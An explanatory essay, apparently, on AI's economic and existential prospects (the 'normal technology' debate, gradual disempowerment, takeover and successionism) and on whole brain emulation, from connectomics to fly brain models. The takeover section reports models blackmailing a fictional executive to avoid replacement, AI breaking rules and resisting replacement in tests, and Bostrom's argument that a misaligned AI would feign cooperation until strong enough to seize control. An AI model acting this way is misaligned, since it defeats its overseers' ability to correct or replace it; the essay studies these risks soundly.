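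About a quarter of American business establishments use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Employment changes more slowly than AI's capabilities because a company has to buy a system, test it and reorganise the work before it needs fewer people.

Employment figures would be a poor guide even without the delay. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI takes over nine of them. Each worker can then produce ten times as much, and if customers buy ten times as much at the lower price, nobody loses a job. When AI learns the tenth task, the employer no longer needs the worker. We would therefore expect healthy employment both if AI will always need human partners and if it is one step short of replacing them. A bad jobs report wouldn't settle the matter either, since interest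 rates and immigration also affect hiring.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the main case that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and people and organisations changing how they work. The last stage is slow, and faster invention does little to speed it up. In medicine and other fields where errors can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

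Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could deliver power wherever it was needed, and to redesign factories, training and labour law accordingly.

Narayanan and Kapoor use software engineering as a test case because AI is strong there and regulation is light. They divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up writing the code. In a study of 100,000 developers, AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%. Radiology has followed a similar course. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, yet has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

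Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that automates its own research soon transforms the world. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not cautious hospitals. Doctors consulted ChatGPT without waiting for their employers. The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI now. The critics cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024.

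The critics' more important objection is that AI companies face few barriers to using AI themselves, and that self-improving AI could then overcome the barriers elsewhere. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in months, so AI that learned as efficiently as people might not need decades of road tests. This argument is fair for driving but weaker for medicine, where trials take years however good the researcher is.

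In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved recursive self-improvement. They later published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which the *AI 2027* team expected progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automated AI research.

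In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said the framework would hold unless there was such a discontinuity. But he argued that nothing a company achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His team had found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

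Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. By summer 2026 the best bots had matched professional forecasters, which makes that prediction look less likely to hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the evidence on jobs has mostly supported Narayanan and Kapoor so far. Their timescale is less comforting than it sounds, though, because the century has more than seven decades left.

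### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without a sudden leap in AI or AI systems plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly rely on people's work to produce what people want.

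If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and what they chose to buy would matter less. Managers who insisted on human oversight would lose business to rivals who didn't. Companies that had grown rich from AI could then lobby for favourable laws, which would make it harder for governments to protect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while making fewer of the decisions. In their worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

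Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes in his own name, extends the argument to armies and taxes. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) points out that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A state with autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres might not need it, even if it still held elections. Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, although Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remained one.

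The main objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for assuming that every feedback loop makes matters worse and that society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI alone to cause serious conflict, which could stop or redirect it. Local campaigns have already led developers to cancel data centres, which supports his view. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that strikes, votes and boycotts work because institutions need people, so the longer people wait to resist, the less effect they will have. If both are right, people have the most leverage early, when the danger is hardest to see.

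Very little of this has happened. Companies are under pressure to delegate work to AI, and capital's share of American income has been rising, but human labour still earns most of it and no government can function without its people. Narayanan thinks a world in which AIs owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the AIs were well aligned, but he expects that law and politics can prevent it.

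### AI with goals of its own

Takeover is the route that worries many AI researchers most. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that a system could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, the system would usually be more likely to achieve it if it stayed switched on, kept that goal and acquired more resources. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to cooperate while it was weak and to seize control once it was strong enough.

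In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that developers do not write an AI's goals, and that training may produce goals that match the intended ones only in situations like those it covered. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people then invented sweeteners with almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and that everyone would die as a result.

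| Premise | Main objection |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal | Some goals are much likelier than others, because developers train AI on human writing and human approval |
| Training will not produce the intended goals | Today's models mostly do what people want, and a near miss might be good enough |
| Almost any goal is a reason to seek power | This applies to open-ended goals, and much less to a system that completes a limited task and stops |
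| A superintelligence would win | It would need factories, energy and human help, and people could use other AI systems against it |
| People would get only one chance | Weaker systems would fail first and give warning |

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the last objection that precautions which work on an AI too weak to take over may fail on one that is strong enough, and that nobody can safely test whether they will. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard, even if its goals were wrong. The incidents of 2026 count against this view. Ball notes that in the Hugging Face attack, AI agents built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not foreseen. In simulated companies that Anthropic set up in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

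Researchers have seen AI break rules to achieve its aims, and resist replacement in tests. They have not seen an AI secretly pursue a goal of its own for months, or gain power that people could not take back. This evidence makes it reasonable to fear a takeover, but it does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, which requires every premise in the table to hold in a strong form.

### Succession by choice

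Some people think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, a view called successionism. Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would inherit the future as children normally do.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argues that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. The last step of his argument is also doubtful because the most intelligent people seldom run countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more.

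Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, argues that AI replacing humanity could be good under certain conditions. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. Faggella opposes a hasty race to build AGI because it could produce an unworthy successor, so his practical advice for now is close to that of people who reject succession altogether. His proposal depends on a test for consciousness in AI, which nobody has.

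In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should refuse to build superhuman general AI. He calls it a "replacement species" that might treat people well or badly, but would control the future either way. He proposes legal limits on the computing that developers may use to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would still allow powerful tools that lack this combination. Aguirre doesn't rule out building something more independent one day, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide, rather than a few competing companies.

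Ball also rejects succession, and calls his position "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he told a Harvard audience in October that people are entitled to remain in charge because they built civilisation. The student reviewer agreed with the conclusion but thought Ball had not explained what makes human life valuable. A successionist could also accept that people built civilisation but deny that this entitles them to decide what comes next.

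Few people openly support AI replacing humanity, and others' resignation may matter more than their enthusiasm. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from the lecture, Ball writes that many people in the industry quietly assume humans will lose their primacy. He imagines a company whose AI does everything better without human involvement, giving its owners a strong incentive to give up control. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi says organisations already succeed by giving more and more of themselves over to AI. Others in the industry object. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

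### Copied people as workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which copies of human minds displace human workers. The book assumes that whole brain emulation arrives before AI can match people at most jobs. Companies scan perhaps a few hundred of the most productive people and run vast numbers of copies, which Hanson calls ems. An em needs no schooling because it already has the original's skills. Since anyone can make another copy for the price of the hardware, competition drives an em's wage down to roughly the cost of running it.

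Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a biological person, and the economy to double every month or so. Ordinary people couldn't compete for jobs and would have to live on investments. At that rate, an investment that kept pace with the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so even a modest shareholder would become rich. Someone with no savings would depend on charity or the state. The era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

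The book applies ordinary economics to an imaginary technology, and much of the reasoning is sound if its assumptions hold. Two of those assumptions are that governments would let companies copy people freely and that the ems would go on respecting the property of slower, idle humans. Copies of ambitious people might also rebel if their pay barely covered their electricity, although Hanson expects employers to choose minds that would accept it.

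A bigger problem for Hanson's scenario is the order of events, since AI already does many kinds of skilled work and nobody has faithfully emulated even an animal's brain. AI companies can also train a model once and run as many copies as they have computers for, which is the advantage Hanson expected from ems. An employer would choose an em over ordinary AI only if it did something better or more cheaply, or if customers or the law required a human mind. Hanson's scenario also needs a scan detailed enough to copy a human brain, and nobody has made one.

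## Mapping a brain in enough detail to copy it

The largest nervous system that anyone has mapped neuron by neuron belongs to a male fruit fly. It has 166,691 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. A whole brain emulation has to start from a connectome, which is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, slice or expand it, photograph it under a microscope, trace every neuron through the images and correct the mistakes.

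### Preserving the tissue

Brain cells begin to break down within minutes of losing their blood supply. Researchers therefore pump an aldehyde fixative, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, through an animal's blood vessels as it dies. The fixative binds proteins together and holds the cells in place. This preserves the brain well enough for a laboratory that will slice it within weeks, but a person hoping to have their brain scanned might have to wait decades.

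In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published a method for storing brains long-term, called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. They fixed the brain with glutaraldehyde, slowly replaced much of its water with ethylene glycol (the main ingredient of antifreeze), and cooled it to −135 °C. This made the liquid harden like glass without forming ice crystals, which would tear the cells. When they rewarmed rabbit and pig brains and examined them with an electron microscope, the membranes and synapses looked intact. The method won both of the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes, for a small mammal in 2016 and a large one in 2018.

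The method preserves the shapes of the cells, their connections and most of their proteins. It loses all electrical activity and many small molecules, and it rules out biological revival because the fixative kills every cell it reaches. Ordinary cryonics, Kurzweil's fallback plan, leaves out the fixative to keep revival conceivable. But the antifreeze then draws water out of the brain and shrinks it, which makes the connections much harder to see. Nobody has shown that either method preserves a mammal's memories, because nobody can yet read a memory from dead tissue.

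The good results also came from healthy animals whose blood vessels were still open. After a natural death, clots can block the fixative from reaching parts of the brain. For the best preservation, the procedure would have to begin at death or slightly before it, which most countries' laws would not allow.

### Why imaging destroys the brain

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is about 20 to 30 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists usually want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres wide. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) allows voxels a few tens of nanometres wide. The difference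 matters because doubling the width of a voxel cuts the amount of data to an eighth.

No instrument can image a whole living brain in such detail. A typical MRI voxel is about a millimetre wide and can contain 16,000 human neurons. Microscopes can pick out individual cells in a living mouse, but only about 1.5 millimetres deep, because tissue scatters light. Today's researchers therefore have to kill the animal, remove its brain and cut it up, whereas Moravec's imaginary surgeon scanned a conscious patient.

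To prepare brain tissue for electron microscopy, researchers stain it with heavy metals, which make the membranes stand out, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. Some laboratories cut all the slices before imaging them. Others image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and image the newly exposed surface, destroying the tissue as they go.

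Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers soak a piece of brain in a gel that swells in water, attach the brain's molecules to the gel, soften the tissue and add water. The molecules move apart while keeping roughly the same arrangement, but the original tissue does not survive this process either. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. After a sixteenfold expansion, it can distinguish objects that were originally about 16 nanometres apart.

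| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging speed | 100 to 200 million voxels a second with a 91-beam machine | 17 million voxels a second in a 2025 test detailed enough to trace every neuron |
| Equipment | $0.5 million to $10 million per microscope | Ordinary light microscopes; about $175,000 to $250,000 for one fast design |
| Molecules | Shows very few directly | Can label more than 20 proteins |
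| Record | Entire fly nervous systems | About a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in the same test |

The 2025 test of a method called LICONN took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. A 91-beam electron microscope would need about 80 years, but it costs far more, so expansion could still be cheaper. Researchers have imaged whole mouse brains after a threefold expansion, in about a day for each colour, but at far too low a resolution to trace every neuron. Sharper expansion methods have so far worked only on small pieces, and uneven swelling could distort the wiring in a whole brain. X-rays can image thicker samples and have resolved single synapses, but they usually require a synchrotron, which is a large particle accelerator, and high doses damage the tissue.

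### Tracing and proofreading

Software then has to work out which parts of each image belong to the same neuron. It first aligns the images, because a slight shift can make one neuron's branch appear to continue as another's. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe Google's flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and find all the other pixels that belong to the same object. The software can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge different neurons into one.

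Even rare mistakes add up. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software goes wrong once in 10,000 slices, the chance of following the whole axon correctly is

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

With one mistake per million slices, the chance rises to 95%, but it falls to 0.7% for an axon ten centimetres long, which is not unusual in a human brain. People therefore have to check the results, a job called proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading the nearby branches of a single axon in the mouse cortex takes 40 hours, which would cost about $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour.

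PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google and its partners, automates much of this work. It generates many possible ways to join the fragments, and a second model, which processes a larger area, rates how plausible the resulting neurons look. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it made proofreading up to 84 times faster on high-quality electron microscope images. Januszewski and Jain write that training it on synthetic neurons has since improved its speed and accuracy.

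Automation has had a smaller effect on finished maps so far. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that helped complete the map of the male fly. By checking the fragments the software selected, people could make 90% of the necessary merges with 20% of the effort. The software also examined a million loose fragments and attached 200,000 of them without human review, but this raised the completeness of the wiring by only 1.3 percentage points.

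### Barcodes and synapse types

Protein barcodes could make neurons easier to trace by giving them different labels. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins, and each neuron makes a random selection of them. The researchers then stain the tissue for one group of proteins after another. If two fragments contain the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing.

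Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, introduced PRISM, a barcoding method from E11 Bio, the nonprofit where he works. It labels neurons with 18 proteins, each present or absent, giving 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. If these were equally common, about 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each combination. This sharing may not matter much, because software mainly needs to tell a neuron from its neighbours. In a test on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did.

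Getting barcodes into every neuron is difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the better viruses reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so the method can't help anyone whose brain is already in storage. A person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying.

Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes a way to map connections between neurons by sequencing RNA instead of taking images. Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois gave mouse neurons RNA barcodes, extracted the synapses and sequenced the pairs of barcodes found together. The group mapped more than 1,000 neurons this way. The method is fast, but it only identifies which cells are connected and doesn't record their shapes, which an emulation would probably need.

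A useful map must also record each synapse's type, above all whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In expanded tissue, antibodies can mark proteins found at only one of the two types. Electron microscope images don't show those proteins, so software has to infer which chemical a synapse releases from its appearance. For the fly, these predictions largely agree with earlier ones. But even a correct label leaves out the synapse's strength, which a working model would also need.

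### From a worm to a fly

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*. They spent about 15 years combining images from several worms and tracing the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC LMB, where they worked, gives the dates of the main maps since.

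| Map | Published | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | Traced by hand |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | About 3,000 | Not given |
| Female fly brain | 2024 | About 140,000 | 33 person-years |
| Female fly brain and nerve cord | Mid-2026 | About 156,000 | 38.6 person-years |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,691 | 44 person-years |

The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature*, took 155 proofreaders about three and a half years. The male map appeared in *Cell* on 3 September. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) used it in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* to make the first full comparison of male and female fly brains. They found 262 types of neuron unique to males and 69 unique to females.

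Each of the three adult fly maps took about half an hour of human work per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. The newer two cover more of the body and have more detailed labels, so this comparison slightly understates any gains in efficiency. Still, no completed map has yet needed dramatically less proofreading work per neuron, although tests of new software suggest this is possible.

These maps also have gaps that the neuron counts don't reflect. Both of the 2026 maps lack the lamina, the first stage of the fly's visual system. In test samples from the *Nature* map, the software found 78% of the synapses, and 87% of the synapses it reported were real. Only 18% of the detected synapses connect two identified cells. In the rest, at least one side belongs to a fragment that isn't attached to an identified cell. The relative strengths of connections between cell types still agree well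 with earlier maps, so the missing synapses may not matter much for studying how a typical fly's brain works.

Mapping errors would matter more for copying an individual than for studying brains in general. Even genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections. A neuroscientist can learn a great deal from an average worm, but someone who hopes to survive as software needs a map of their own brain with few mistakes, and can't use anyone else's brain to fill in missing connections.

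### Fish, mice and people

The first complete map of a vertebrate brain will probably be of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. Researchers have imaged several whole brains and traced them automatically, but by September 2026 they had not finished proofreading any. Google's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring of one fish's brain with recordings of that brain's activity while the fish was alive. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that scientists also plan to map adult *Danionella*, a related group of tiny fish.

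The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons. Two American projects are trying to map pieces of up to ten cubic millimetres. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a British plan to buy a multibeam electron microscope, the first of its kind in the country, and to move from flies to vertebrates, including parts of the mouse brain.

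The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had finished 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The table shows how much mapping larger brains would cost at different prices per neuron.

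| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43 | $100 million | $123 billion |
| 1.2 cents | $0.8 million | $1 billion |

Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would therefore require the cost to fall another 8,600-fold. Between 1986 and 2025 the cost halved about every five years, and at that pace the rest of the fall would take about 70 years. A steady pace is only a guess, since one successful piece of software could reduce the cost as much as several halvings. A fall of this size has a precedent, since the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen even further, as Kurzweil often points out.

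The $100 figure understates the cost of mapping larger brains, however. Human neurons have longer branches than a fish larva's, and more tissue around each one to image and trace. A fish larva's brain has about 800 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), a mouse's about 7,000 and a person's about 14,000. If cost were proportional to volume, at today's prices the mouse brain would cost about nine times as much as the table shows, and the human brain about 17 times as much.

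### Ten billion dollars or a hundred million

In 2023 Wellcome, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the main figures as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years of work. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Payne's breakdown of the same estimate adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons with software.

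The Asimov Press essay argues that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce a mouse map for $100 million in about five years. Payne had also predicted that costs would fall a hundredfold within five years. He works for the organisation that is developing the barcodes and was looking for partners, but he sets out his assumptions. He expects expansion microscopy to make imaging ten times cheaper and better software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. On Wellcome's figures, those two steps would cost between $28 million and $110 million, which leaves little or nothing for proofreading.

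So the claim depends on people having almost nothing left to correct, and PATHFINDER may still leave them too much. Asimov Press gives its speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of human work, as the 84-fold improvement suggests, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. That would cost $74 million at $10 an hour, but $260–780 million at the rates implied by Wellcome's estimate. The 84-fold improvement was also measured on electron microscope images, and may be smaller in expanded tissue.

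The five-year timetable assumes rapid growth too. Payne wanted to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year. The barcode test covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. A whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger, so reaching that volume at Payne's pace would take almost five years without any delays, which makes the timetable look optimistic. But if the new methods work together at full scale, a total cost of $300–900 million seems achievable, about a twenty-fifth of Wellcome's estimate.

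Even if a mouse brain could be mapped for $100 million, mapping a human brain by the same methods would cost about $240 billion, because it has about 2,400 times the volume. With electron microscopes, imaging alone would cost around half a trillion dollars at Wellcome's rate. A 91-beam machine would need about 190,000 years to scan one human brain, so finishing in ten years would take 19,000 machines.

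### Storing the images

The number of voxels is the brain's volume divided by the volume of one voxel. If each voxel measures 10 nanometres on each side, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them. Zanichelli and colleagues assume two bytes per voxel.

| Brain | Volume | Voxels | Raw data | Compressed 128-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 0.04 mm³ | 4 × 10¹³ | 80 terabytes | 0.6 terabytes |
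| Mouse | 500 mm³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 exabyte | 8 petabytes |
| Human | 1.2 million mm³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 zettabytes | 19 exabytes |

The uncompressed images of one human brain would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage, estimated at 16 zettabytes (16 billion terabytes) in 2025. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold and still traced the neurons successfully. At that ratio, the images of a human brain would fit into a few of the largest data centres. Barcodes would increase the total, because each extra colour adds another set of images.

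Payne estimates that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, more than ten times the entire $100 million budget in the newer claim. Staying within that budget therefore depends on processing the images as they arrive and discarding most of the data.

The finished wiring diagram would take up roughly a petabyte, less than a millionth of the space needed for the raw images. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and about ten bytes are enough to identify the two neurons that each one connects. But this list of connections would leave out the size of each synapse, the shapes of the neurons' branches and everything else visible in the tissue. Once researchers have sliced the brain and deleted the images, they can't recover a detail that turns out to matter.

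## Turning a brain map into a working emulation

A connectome shows which neurons are connected at one moment, but the brain keeps changing. To run the map as a program, modellers need rules for when each neuron fires and how strongly each synapse affects the next cell. They can't yet measure most of these properties across a whole brain, so they estimate some and assume the rest. This has worked surprisingly well for a few simple behaviours of the fruit fly, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of any animal.

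### From connections to equations

Most neurons signal with spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. The simplest widely used model of such a cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It ignores the cell's shape and tracks one voltage, which rises or falls with the cell's inputs and leaks back towards a resting level. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for 127,400 neurons of a female fly's brain:

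T dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest)

τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is the resting voltage (−52 millivolts) and g is the input still acting on the cell. T, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, and τ, 5 milliseconds, how quickly an input fades. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and stays inactive for 2.2 milliseconds. Each cell i that receives synapses from the firing cell j then gets an extra input:

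g_i → g_i + w_ij,  w_ij = ±s_ij × 0.275 mV

The number of synapses from cell j to cell i, s_ij, comes from the connectome. Software inferred the sign, which is positive if cell j excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The voltages and times come from earlier experiments and models, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which Shiu and colleagues adjusted until sugar made a feeding neuron fire at a realistic rate.

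An input fades while the neuron's voltage is still rising, so the voltage rises by at most about 16% of the input's starting size. A resting neuron in this model therefore needs simultaneous signals from about 160 excitatory synapses to raise its voltage by the 7 millivolts required to fire.

More realistic models describe how a spike arises. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equation in 1952, after experiments on squid nerves:

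C dv/dt = I − g_Na m³h(v − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(v − E_K) − g_L(v − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium ions, by potassium ions and by a general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the ion channels have opened. They lie between 0 and 1, and each has its own equation. A modeller can also divide a neuron into many compartments with separate voltages, because a branch can process signals before they reach the cell body. These details bring the model closer to biology, but somebody has to measure the values that each added term needs.

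### What the map leaves out

| Missing information | Why it matters | In the 2024 fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | One strong synapse can do the work of several weak ones | All synapses equally strong |
| Thresholds and other electrical properties | They decide how readily a cell fires | Identical in every neuron |
| Spontaneous activity | Inhibition has an effect only on cells that would otherwise be active | None |
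| Neuromodulators, such as dopamine | They change how whole circuits respond | Left out |
| Gap junctions, which connect cells electrically | Signals pass without a chemical synapse | Left out |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | They regulate the chemicals around synapses | Left out |
| Rules of learning | Synapses change with experience | Left out |

Some of these guesses matter much more than others. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger, the share of correct predictions fell from 91% to 85% or 88%. But they had also assumed that the chemical glutamate always inhibits neurons, although in flies it can also excite them. When they assumed instead that it excites them, false alarms in one experiment rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

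Neuromodulators are probably the most serious omission. The neuroscientist Eve Marder showed decades ago that they can make the same small circuit in a crustacean's stomach produce different rhythms, so even a perfect wiring map would not show which rhythm the circuit was producing. The roundworm *C. elegans* makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that often act as neuromodulators, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

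### Why a map needs recordings

Modellers can adjust a model's unknown properties until its activity matches recordings of a living brain. They can then check the result against other recordings that they set aside.

Recording neurons' activity is often not enough to work out how strongly they are connected. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together and neuron C fires just afterwards. A might be driving C, or B might, or both, and every combination of strengths with the same total fits the recording equally well. An experimenter can find out by silencing A. Researchers have done something similar for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, by activating one cell with light and watching the others. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because some communication bypasses synapses.

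Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, let alone every spike. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. Both rely on dyes or proteins that glow when calcium enters an active cell. The microscopes usually take between one and 30 pictures a second, so a neuron can fire several times between pictures. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they reach a few thousand neurons at most.

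These limits are hard to overcome together. To record every spike, a microscope would have to scan the entire brain hundreds of times a second, which leaves little time to collect light from each cell. Brighter illumination helps, but it also bleaches the glowing molecules and heats the tissue. With newer molecules that respond directly to voltage, researchers have followed tens of thousands of neurons in larval fish at close to the speed of spikes, but only for short periods. In a mammal, most of the brain lies too deep for any such microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn in small animals how structure determines activity and use that knowledge to fill the gaps in larger brains, which will work only if the same rules hold in both.

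### The fly model and living flies

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, so activity in MN9 is a sign that the fly is about to eat. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network and reached MN9 every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only one of 100 simulations. The model's response to sugar therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring.

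They also tested the model in living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and ten of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also lifted the proboscis. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but 92 of the 106 had no effect, so a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87%. Shiu and colleagues reported that 91% of the model's 164 predictions across all tests agreed with experiments, or 84% when this test was excluded.

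The model's most persuasive predictions were surprising ones. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to mild salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments in real flies showed the same effect. The model also did well at predicting how touch-sensitive neurons make a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of these neurons have many synapses onto the same key cell, but only one group activated it strongly in the model, and experiments in flies confirmed this.

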